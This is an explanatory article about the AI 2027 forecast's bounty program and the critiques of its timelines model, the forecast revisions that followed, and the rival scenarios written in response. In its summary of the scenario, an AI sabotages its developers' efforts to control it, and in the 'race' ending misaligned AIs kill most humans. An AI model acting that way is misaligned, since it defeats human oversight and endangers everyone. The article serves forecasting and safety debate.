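# AI 2027's payments for errors, disagreements and alternative scenarios

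## What AI 2027 forecast and what its authors offered to pay for

AI 2027 is a scenario forecast, a concrete story of one possible future that its authors tried to make as accurate as they could. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. The story came with research supplements on when superhuman AI might arrive, how fast progress would then go, computing power, security, and the goals AIs might develop. The project invited the public to dispute the story and the supplements, and offered cash to people who found an error, changed the authors' minds or wrote a good alternative scenario.

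### The scenario and its two endings

The story opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AIs for AI research, and by early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In 2027 the AIs take over coding and then the rest of the research. China steals a copy of one of them. Within about a year OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Along the way, its staff find signs that the newest model is sabotaging their efforts to control it, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down with a Chinese rival two months behind.

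The endings split at that decision. In the "race" ending, the committee continues, the AIs build successors that share their goals, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building its AIs and, with only a few months to spare, gets models that do what people intend. The authors found the race ending more plausible. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they added the slowdown ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were.

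The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says in its introduction, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Lifland told Filan that the authors wrote down what they thought most likely on the big questions (timing, whether the AIs would be misaligned, how far the government would get involved) and then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. He recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs end up with perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

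Lifland also suspected that the story contains too few strange events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but it has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once over three years. So showing that some detail of AI 2027 is improbable does not by itself show that it is a mistake.

### What the dates refer to

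The year in the title came from Kokotajlo's forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work that people do. The project's detailed research on timing was about a narrower milestone, the superhuman coder, which the story also places in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that a company could run with 5% of its computing budget in 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers. Each copy must on average finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not include deciding which experiments to run.

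They estimated when such a system would arrive using a simulation, the timelines model, which offers two methods. The first extends a trend in time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people an hour. The simulation starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and runs until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The second method, which Lifland trusted more, estimates when AIs will roughly match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and the real job, such as handling very large codebases or working without automatic feedback.

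Each method produces a spread of dates, which can be summarised by its mode, the single most likely date, or its median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If a forecaster allows for a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the mode, sometimes by years. In April 2025, Lifland's version of the time-horizon method gave a mode of 2026 and a median of August 2027. The benchmark method gave a mode of 2027 and a median of December 2028.

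The AI Futures Project's blog post *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, published a few weeks after the launch, gave an intuitive reason for the difference. Suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and that any of them would delay AI. None belongs in a story made of likely events. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

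The scenario roughly followed the mode, or most likely timeline. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 when the project began and had slipped to 2028 by publication. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because moving it "would be annoying". Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Some readers still took 2027 for the team's central estimate, and in November 2025 the team added a note about mode and median to the introduction.

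### Review before publication

The offers to the public added to a good deal of checking. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the text, and AI 2027 drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which groups act out the development of advanced AI. (The scenario's introduction gives about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people.) An exercise takes 8 to 14 players about four hours. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. That makes it a reasonable test of how governments and companies might react, but it doesn't test when a superhuman coder will arrive, since the players have one from the start.

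The reviewers the project thanked by name include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods. It is harder to establish how closely each of them read the work. The pseudonymous writer titotal, a later critic of the project, wrote that some reviewers saw only bits of it. In the comments on titotal's critique, one reader replied that Marcus had received the full draft with all the background research, and that "only read bits of it" would be more accurate.

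FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate numbers on timelines, takeoff and revenue. Its forecasters were noticeably slower than the authors on the arrival of a superhuman coder, as the April 2025 estimates from Lifland and Jurkovic show:

| Median, with 80% interval | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
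| Benchmark method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

To their credit, the authors published these later dates beside their own. However, comparing the two sets of dates would not reveal a flaw in the model's structure, because both sides shared it. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that FutureSearch's forecasters took over the benchmark method from the AI Futures Project and endorsed it. The two sides disagreed about the inputs. For example, FutureSearch estimated 18 months for the step to working without automatic feedback, while Lifland estimated 6.

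### The four offers

The AI Futures Project announced what it called a "bets and bounties program" on the About page. It had four parts:

- For errors: "If you find an error in our work we'll pay you $100."
- For changes of mind: "at least $250" to anyone who could "change our mind on an important forecast", provided that the authors "would have written the scenario substantially differently" as a result.
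- For other disagreements: "If you disagree about a forecast, we'd love to find a bet."
- For rival stories: "If you can write a high-quality alternative scenario, we'll pay you $2,500."

To show how good an alternative scenario had to be, the authors named three existing ones that would have qualified: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. All three predate AI 2027, so an entry did not have to answer it point by point. However, a note in AI 2027's October 2027 chapter, shortly before the endings split, encourages that kind of answer by inviting readers to branch off "from wherever you think we first start to go wrong".

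A link below the offers points to more information, but the fuller rules could not be found. Without them, it isn't known who judged the submissions, whether there was a deadline or a cap on the total, or how to submit an error or a scenario. For bets, the blog post on reactions asked people to fill in a form or tag one of the authors on Twitter. The introduction to AI 2027 also promised "thousands in prizes to the best alternative scenarios", which sounds more like a contest than the About page's offer of $2,500 for any scenario that was good enough. It's unclear which was intended.

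The wording leaves a lot to the authors' judgment, because only they can say whether their minds have changed or what they would have written if they had known better. The conditional phrasing does help critics in one way, since the authors could pay them without rewriting anything. Lifland told Filan that rewriting the story to take place in 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

### Errors, disagreements and alternative scenarios

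The program paid for three different kinds of criticism, and some invented cases help to separate them.

The error bounty is well suited to mistakes that a critic and the authors can confirm by looking at a chart or the code, even if they expect completely different futures. For example, a chart might give the computing power of a training run as ten times what the project's own supplement implies, or a line in the public simulation code might add two numbers where the documentation calls for multiplying them. The correction doesn't have to matter to the forecast.

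Now suppose an economist accepts every figure and every line of code but objects to one of the assumptions. Lifland gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth in time horizons, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before (10% less, in the simulation). The economist argues that 10% would be a better probability. Nobody can look up the right answer. A good deal depends on it, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 10 working years, or 20,000 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that is

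16.3 × 4.5 ≈ 73 months,

or about six years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 ≈ 37 months,

or about three. (The real simulation also includes AI speeding up its own development, and other adjustments.) This is a disagreement, and the economist collects the change-of-mind payment only by persuading the authors, and only if the point is big enough to have changed the story.

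The second condition is stricter than it looks. Kokotajlo's median moved by a year before publication, and the team did not change the story's dates. An argument that pushed the median back another year, but left 2027 or 2028 as the most likely time, might well have failed to qualify. Lifland also told Filan that the timelines supplement mainly explained the authors' reasoning and did not generate the plot. A critic could therefore find serious flaws in the timelines model without undermining the authors' reasons for setting the story in 2027.

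The scenario prize rewards the quality of an alternative scenario, so an entrant need not find a mistake in AI 2027 or convince its authors that the alternative is likely. For example, a novelist could enter a story in which a blockade of Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips in 2026 and superhuman coders arrive only in 2035. The authors could pay the prize while still thinking their own version more probable.

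In practice the categories run together. The clearest real case is a bug that the project disclosed in December 2025, in a note added to the supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic. The benchmark method allows for AIs speeding up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives, using a multiplier on the pace of progress. A multiplier of 1.1, for instance, means that research goes 10% faster than it would without AI. The authors intended only the part above 1 to grow exponentially. In their example the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, and halfway through it should be

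0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) + 1 ≈ 1.87.

The code applied the growth to the whole multiplier and got

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) ≈ 3.06.

The simulated AIs sped up research far too much in the middle years, and fixing this changes the method's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

This is an error, since the code did something the authors hadn't intended, but its effect is as large as that of many disagreements over assumptions. Under the wording of the offers, reporting it would clearly have earned $100. Whether it could also have earned $250 or more depends on whether the authors would have changed the story for a median nine months later, and the history of Kokotajlo's median suggests that they wouldn't have. Reviewers also missed the error before publication, which isn't very surprising if most of them were reading the prose rather than the code.

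Disagreements can also look like errors. If a simulation gives absurd results when someone feeds it unusual starting values, a critic may call that a defect, while the authors may call it a simplification that works in the range they care about. The label would determine whether the critic gets a flat $100 or has to change the authors' minds to be paid. The project did not always keep the two categories separate. It later announced a $500 award to titotal for a critique that pointed out outright mistakes and also disputed the method. A rival scenario could also contain an argument that changes the authors' minds about, for example, China's prospects, and the published wording leaves open whether its writer could then claim two payments.

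## Errors and disagreements: what critics found, what was paid and what changed

The AI Futures Project has publicly reported two payments for criticism of AI 2027, $500 each to Peter Johnson and titotal. Both examined the timelines model, mainly its time-horizon method.

### How a run of the time-horizon method works

Each run of the simulation goes through these steps, using either Lifland's or Jurkovic's estimates:

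1. It starts from an 80% time horizon of exactly 15 minutes.
2. It draws the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was only 1.5 months, against Lifland's 10 working years.
3. It draws the current doubling time. The central value is 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9.
4. It picks a shape for the trend. In Lifland's version, 45% of runs are superexponential and another 10% are subexponential, with doublings that get slower. In the rest, the doubling time stays constant.
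5. It adds up the doublings, plus a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.
6. It converts the total into calendar time. The total is in months of progress at the 2024 pace, so the code moves forward a day at a time and credits each day with extra progress as AIs speed up research. The speed-up applies to algorithms but not to the growth of computing power, and the code averages the two. If AIs make algorithmic research three times as fast, one day counts as two.

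Many runs with different draws give the spread of dates. In the original version, however, every run began at 15 minutes, and every superexponential run shortened each doubling by the same 10%.

### Johnson's sloth with an abacus

Johnson, who posts on Reddit as Mambo-12345, noticed that the superexponential runs hardly depend on their starting point. The AI Futures Project summarised his objection a few weeks after the launch: in these runs, even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to artificial general intelligence within a few years.

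The reason is a geometric series. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, then all the doublings there could ever be take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, or in January 2029 if the clock starts in April 2025. The starting horizon doesn't appear anywhere in the sum. Johnson tried the simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds in place of 15 minutes, which adds about 36 doublings. Before counting any speed-up from AI, the time needed to reach Lifland's 10 working years is then:

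| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the first AI 60 billion times worse adds more than 13 years in one column and eight months in the other. In Johnson's run of the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with a constant doubling time now took so long. So close to half of the model was insensitive to its starting point, though the model as a whole was not.

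The project first replied that it had implemented the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty" way that nobody should apply to arbitrary starting conditions, and that the benchmark method was much less affected. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, gave a fuller answer, arguing that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that the AI has a 4.5-month doubling time when it reaches 15 minutes. Under that rule, the 15-nanosecond AI would start with a doubling time of about 16 years and need roughly 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

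This seems like a good reply about the starting point, but it doesn't address the other end of the curve, where the same arithmetic applies. Jurkovic's required horizon is about 80 times shorter than Lifland's, which makes a difference of 28 months with a constant doubling time but less than 8 months in the superexponential case. In these runs, setting a demanding threshold for a superhuman coder therefore adds very little time, even though it looks cautious. The result depends mostly on the choice of a 4.5-month initial doubling time and a 10% reduction with each doubling.

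### What titotal found

titotal, a computational physicist, published a much longer critique of the timelines model in June 2025. It credited Johnson's experiment as the inspiration for a closer look at the curve. Lifland had checked a draft for factual errors, and he replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted three mistakes.

One was a graph in an AI 2027 box that showed time horizons climbing steeply towards a superhuman coder in March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo had both shared versions of it as evidence that new AI systems were matching the forecast. titotal showed that the curve didn't come from the timelines model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15. Lifland then compared the curve with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder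 in March 2027 and agreed that it wasn't representative of them.

Another error was in an argument for superexponential growth. The supplement cited the fact that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them as a reason to expect faster growth. titotal pointed out that this shorter delay means the true trend is slower than release dates suggest. If GPT-4 sat unreleased for seven months and a newer model for only one, the two were finished further apart than they were released. Lifland withdrew the argument.

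The remaining mistake concerned RE-Bench, the starting point of the benchmark method. titotal showed that the forecasters' dates for matching the best humans on RE-Bench didn't fit the time-horizon trend used elsewhere in the model. Lifland conceded that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't have been included.

He also agreed that the write-up was unclear in several places. The "exponential" case was really faster than exponential once AIs began to speed up research. And although the supplement displayed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, the simulation ran on the forecasters' own estimates, which they had adjusted by judgment. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's input ran from September 2025 to January 2031. (titotal first accused the authors of leaving these estimates out of the write-up, and retracted that when they pointed to the table.)

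Lifland rejected most of the rest. titotal wanted a forecast with strong support from data or theory, and objected to how many inputs the authors had just estimated. Lifland answered that many factors that obviously matter had no data, and that leaving them out would be worse than guessing. The ceiling on RE-Bench scores illustrates the disagreement. When titotal fitted the same kind of curve without choosing a ceiling in advance, it levelled off almost where AIs already were, which shows that the scores alone were little help in forecasting. But Lifland had a sensible reason for ignoring such a fit, because its ceiling was about 0.5 and existing reference solutions already scored 1.0.

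### The bug in the section Lifland set aside

Lifland's June list omitted the most consequential error. titotal had run the speed-up calculation backwards from 2025, which implied that AI research in 2022 was moving at only about 0.6 times its normal pace, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

Lifland wrote in June that he and Kokotajlo hadn't looked deeply into this section and "probably will not get to this", partly because it dealt mostly with the older version of the model. The speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable to him. He said the critique as a whole wouldn't significantly move their overall median, but later edited the comment to say it plausibly would.

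The strange result for 2022 came from the bug in the research multiplier described earlier. Both methods use this calculation. In the published code, the whole multiplier shrinks as the simulation runs backwards, so it falls below 1, the value that means no help from AI, and keeps falling. If only the part above 1 shrank, the multiplier would settle at 1. titotal had blamed a badly chosen equation, but the authors found that the code didn't match the equation Lifland had intended. In their December response, they acknowledged that running the model backwards before publication would have exposed the problem.

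### How the awards compare with the advertised rates

Neither $500 award follows directly from the advertised rates. At $100 an error, the three mistakes Lifland accepted would have come to $300. Nothing indicates that he reached $500 by adding $100 for each of the two communication faults he singled out. He described the award both as a sign of appreciation and as made under the bounties program, which suggests a round sum for the whole critique.

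The timing of titotal's $500 payment is also odd, because Lifland announced it in June, when he still thought the speed-up section was unlikely to matter. The December response credits titotal with finding the bug but mentions only the same $500. Neither a record of a further payment nor a breakdown of Johnson's award could be found.

### How far the corrections moved the forecast

The nine-month delay from fixing the bug was only part of the total. According to the December response, all the corrections together moved the time-horizon method's median, with Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. These totals include the points raised by both critics and a relatively small contribution from improvements the authors came up with themselves in the month after release.

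Most of the shift probably came before titotal's critique appeared. Lifland had already revised the model in an update dated 7 May 2025, which Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement attributes to feedback, and by June the revised medians for the two methods were 2029 and 2030. A note added to the scenario in July puts the effect of the updates at 18 months. Together with the nine months from the bug, that accounts for the 27 months between August 2027 and November 2029. These figures don't cleanly divide the credit between Johnson and titotal, because titotal had been writing to the team for weeks before publishing and the authors give no separate figure for Johnson's contribution.

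The project called corrections of this size normal in a young field. It cited an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting some key inputs moved the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. The comparison is fair, but it also means that readers in April 2025 should have treated a median of August 2027 as accurate to within a few years at best.

Lifland had done so, setting his overall median at 2030 mostly because he expected factors outside the model to cause delays. In August 2026, he wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that he was glad to have made the adjustment. The critics therefore brought the model closer to what Lifland, one of its builders, already believed.

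### Did anyone earn the change-of-mind payment?

There is no public record of an award specifically for changing the authors' minds. The project described titotal's award as a payment for bugs and mistakes, and otherwise said only that both awards came from the program.

The weight on superexponential growth was the obvious assumption for a critic to challenge. Lifland told titotal that anyone very confident that growth has no inherent superexponential tendency should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still above 10% on Lifland's other assumptions. titotal thought a weight of 40% or more was unjustified.

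titotal's best argument used METR's own data. With only 11 data points, it's easy to find several curves that fit. titotal fitted the project's type of curve, with each doubling taking about 8% less time than the last, and then a different accelerating curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The two were practically indistinguishable up to 2025. By 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon, and the other gives a few months.

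The authors liked this demonstration, and agreed that the recent speed-up in the data was weak evidence for their view. (A footnote to their response shows how weak. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a horizon of 26 minutes. Measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, that implies a doubling time of about seven months, and measured from 1 April, when the simulation starts, the authors got about four. But they counted 3.2 months from April to August when the gap is 4.2, so the second figure should be a little over five.)

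They relied instead on two conceptual arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must eventually double faster and faster. titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, because people could accomplish almost anything given enough time. The dispute is partly about definitions. The authors measure a task by how long people take to do it, not by how hard it is, so an AI would have an infinite horizon if it matched people at everything they can do, quickly and cheaply enough.

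Even if that's right, the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, which the authors accept is conceivable. Lifland guesses, from his own experience of coding, that the effect becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months.

Their other argument is that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one task to the next, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks might be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal suspected the reverse for current AIs, because they learn from huge numbers of examples and there are far fewer tutorials for year-long projects than for short tasks.

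The exchange moved the authors away from titotal's position. In April 2025 the supplement had mentioned the infinite-horizon argument without endorsing it. By December it was one of their two main arguments for superexponential growth, and they thought they should have given such growth a probability above 45%. They conceded only a little on its strength. In their next model's central estimate, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 56 months instead of 45.

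It's hard to see how any of this could have met the payment's other condition, a substantially different scenario. After correcting the old model, AI 2027's authors still considered 2027 a plausible year and gave a superhuman coder about a 30% chance of arriving by the end of it.

### Revisions caused by new data

Later changes to the forecast had less and less to do with the critics. At the end of December 2025, the project replaced the timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which drops RE-Bench and lets readers explore individual simulated runs, something titotal had wanted the authors to do more of. The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep for coding even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so the new dates aren't directly comparable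 with the earlier ones.

| Date | Revision | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Time-horizon median for a superhuman coder about 1.5 years later | Feedback and the authors' own fixes |
| December 2025 | Same median nine months later again | Bug exposed by titotal |
| December 2025 | Automated coder medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) | New model, partly informed by titotal |
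| April 2026 | Automated coder medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | New AI systems and test results |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on the pace of progress |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to faster-than-expected progress in coding. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and newly tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on the fast trend. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one.

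The authors also checked AI 2027 against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

The dispute over superexponential growth may have had a longer-lasting effect in the August update, although the update doesn't credit either critic. Lifland and colleagues demoted time horizons partly because people disagree so strongly about whether growth is superexponential, and the date depends so much on the answer. Their new favourite measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolate the uplift minus 1, the same kind of quantity that the old code had got wrong. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at present and would be 20 for an automated coder, with the uplift minus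 1 doubling every five months. It would therefore take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to go from 1 to 19, which gives a date in spring 2028.

Three months later, the forecast moved much earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this puts AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of AI 2027. A speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace all of a company's human researchers and not only its coders, to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50%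 chance of arriving before 2029.

None of this makes the 2025 corrections wrong. The code did have a bug, and a forecast can reach roughly the right date for bad reasons. But new data changed the authors' overall views much more clearly than the paid criticism did.

### What changed on the site

The project corrected the supplement in stages. Lifland first revised the model without announcing it, and titotal, who had written most of the critique about the original version, dated the revision's release to 8 June 2025. Lifland apologised in his reply for not announcing the update. The project later added a warning to the supplement that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, along with several clarifications that titotal had asked for and a link to the new model.

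The AI Futures Project added the July note about the later median to the scenario's own page, and on 22 November 2025 it added the note about mode and median. In December it replaced the disputed graph. By then the authors had themselves found another bug in the old graph, which made the curve rise too fast in 2025. The new version includes a run from the actual model and curves for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later medians.

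These additions are all in the introduction or in explanatory boxes. The story's timeline has not changed, and OpenBrain still gets its superhuman coder in March 2027.

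## Alternative scenarios: what was written for the prize

The corrected timelines model gave later dates but still described progress towards the same outcome. A reader who thinks that AI will stall, or that a war will cut off the supply of chips, can't report that disagreement as a bug. The disagreement is also hard to express as a change to one number, because different events in 2026 would change what companies, governments and workers do in 2027. An alternative scenario can set out the whole chain of events. Readers can then assess it as critics assessed AI 2027, by asking whether each step follows from the last and checking the predictions as their dates pass.

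Taylor Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Alexander as wanting readers to "say no, that's totally wrong, and write their own thing". Several people did, though not all for the prize.

### Who answered the call

Two works clearly count as responses. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) state at the top of *A Medium Scenario* that they wrote it for AI 2027's call for alternative timelines. AI 2027's authors wrote in December 2025 that titotal had responded to their contest with *Slopworld 2035*.

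*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) doesn't mention the prize, but Kokotajlo judged the story against the prize's standard in the comments, so he at least treated it as an entry. Nothing shows that Alvin Ånestrand entered the *Rogue Replication Timeline*. Ånestrand, who had reviewed AI 2027 before publication, mentions the project's prizes only to say that similar ones would be unaffordable.

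Other people wrote about the subject but, as far as is known, didn't submit anything for the prize. Lunt listed predictions for the end of 2027, for example that AI won't substantially speed up software projects, but didn't connect them into a story. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the scenario section by section and explored some alternatives. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers five scenarios with two endings each, including one in which AI hits technical limits. The Centre got informal feedback from AI 2027's team, but the project was its own.

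### Slopworld 2035

titotal's story is about AI that stays worse than human experts and gets their jobs anyway. It doesn't branch off from a particular month of AI 2027. AI keeps improving at coding and in areas with plenty of data, but the promised miracles never arrive, and by the late 2020s the companies need to start replacing workers to keep the investors happy.

The story follows an invented company, Vastum, which buys an architecture firm and fires 99% of the architects. Customers design buildings by talking to a chatbot. The chatbot only fills in a form, which a conventional program turns into a building made of ready-made rooms. When a customer gets frustrated, a badly paid worker in India secretly takes over. One developer ends up with an apartment block that has no boiler room and constant black mould, but it was so cheap that he makes a bigger profit than usual, and only the tenants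 lose. The same thing happens in medicine, education and science, and the public dismisses the experts who object as people protecting their jobs. Finally, the American military connects an AI-built warning system to its nuclear weapons, and the system mistakes some escaped balloons for missiles.

The main disagreement with AI 2027 is over the step from automated coding to superintelligence. In AI 2027 this step takes less than a year, whereas titotal doesn't think a very good coder could bootstrap its way to superintelligence at all. If that's right, the rest of the story would be wrong even if the date for the superhuman coder were accurate. The catastrophe in Slopworld also doesn't require an AI with bad goals, since a friendly and obedient one could cause it through incompetence.

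titotal wrote that this was not a forecast and probably wouldn't happen. AI 2027's authors nevertheless described it as a scenario forecast like their own, while noting that titotal didn't stand by it as firmly.

titotal also gave a good reason to be careful with the format. People who read fiction suspend their disbelief, and a story has to say that one thing happened, so it's a poor way of expressing uncertainty. For this reason, titotal followed the story with a sourced list of the trends behind it and a discussion of how likely it was. The hidden workers, for example, come from Amazon's supposedly automated shops, where people in India reviewed 70% of transactions. The sources make a decent case that companies will use AI for things it can't do. They give much less support to the idea that nobody would stop them for years, and titotal expected a public backlash to do just that.

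### A Medium Scenario

*A Medium Scenario*, by Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues, describes a world in which AI becomes good enough for most jobs and then stops getting much smarter. The story begins in summer 2025, but the important split from AI 2027 comes in spring 2027. In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives that March and soon leads to automated research. In *A Medium Scenario*, a company called ShutAI releases an AI at about the same time that can take over most office work, but roughly 4% of people are still smarter than the best models. AI research is one of the jobs that need those people, so AI never speeds up its own development very much.

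This story challenges an assumption of the time-horizon method. In it, AIs quickly become reliable and able to work on long tasks, but they barely get better at solving difficult, novel problems. An AI could then work for months without supervision and still not match the best engineer at a leading company. No doubling time would account for this, because the trend could continue exactly as forecast without leading to a superhuman coder.

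The authors then work out what would happen to everybody else. Reported unemployment is 6% in the winter of 2026–27, passes 10% in January 2028 and reaches 25% by the end of 2029. The government gives every adult $1,000 a month. People spend most of their free time on a social network that generates videos and companions for each user. By 2035 medicine is advancing quickly, but the birth rate is close to 0.1 children per woman, and humanity has given up on any great ambitions. (One reader objected that a religious group that kept having children would grow exponentially, which seems a serious problem for this ending.)

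Two things slow AI down in the story. One is a set of tariffs that raises the cost of data centres by about 13%. The AI Futures Project had already answered a similar argument from the writer Azeem Azhar by pointing out that the computing power used for the largest AI grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 13% rise in costs sets a company with a fixed budget back by only

12 × ln(1.13) / ln(4) ≈ 1.1 months.

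The scenario therefore depends almost entirely on the limit on intelligence, as the authors intended. They explain the limit by suggesting that high intelligence may need far more computing power than anyone can supply, whatever the design of the AI. In the comments, they called this plausible but far from certain.

They also appeal to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in a galaxy with so many habitable planets. They argue that if civilisations like ours usually built superintelligence, some of it would have spread through the galaxy by now. This is weak evidence, because the galaxy would look just as empty if life hardly ever got as far as ours has. In that case, we can infer very little from its emptiness about what comes next.

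One of the scenario's predictions already looks wrong. In the scenario, companies automate a portion of AI research in the winter of 2027–28, when doing so is barely worth the cost. By METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably about a year earlier, though there could still be a ceiling somewhere above current systems.

### Yitz's shocks and the most likely story

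Yitz set out to describe a future without superhuman AI this decade, but didn't consider it the most likely one. A trade war in 2025 turns into a depression. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to keep China from seizing it. Replacing it will take more than four years. By the end of 2027 AI companies have run out of ways to get more computing power, and progress has almost stopped.

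Yitz accepted most of AI 2027's technical assumptions and called the differences political, but at least one is technical. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China's best AI is better than its best human researcher, but thousands of copies are only about as useful as ten very fast colleagues because they all think alike. They triple the speed of research, which isn't enough to overcome the shortage of chips. One commenter found the assumption about copies very questionable and thought it an important crux. It probably is, because a company that could get thousands of different researchers out of one model might find a way around the shortage.

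The AI Futures Project replied that all this could happen, and used it to explain why its median was later than its most likely date. This is where the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest came from, with a 30% chance of each. If the three are independent, the possibilities are:

| Number of shocks | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7³ | 34.3% |
| Exactly one | 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² | 44.1% |
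| Exactly two | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 | 18.9% |
| All three | 0.3³ | 2.7% |

Exactly one shock can happen in three ways, each with a 14.7% chance. The future with no shocks has about a 34% chance, which makes it the most likely single story, so someone who can write only one story will leave out all the shocks. But the chance of at least one shock is about 66%. If any one shock would be enough to delay AI by several years, the median forecast has to include that delay. Yitz's story, in which all three shocks happen, is the least likely combination.

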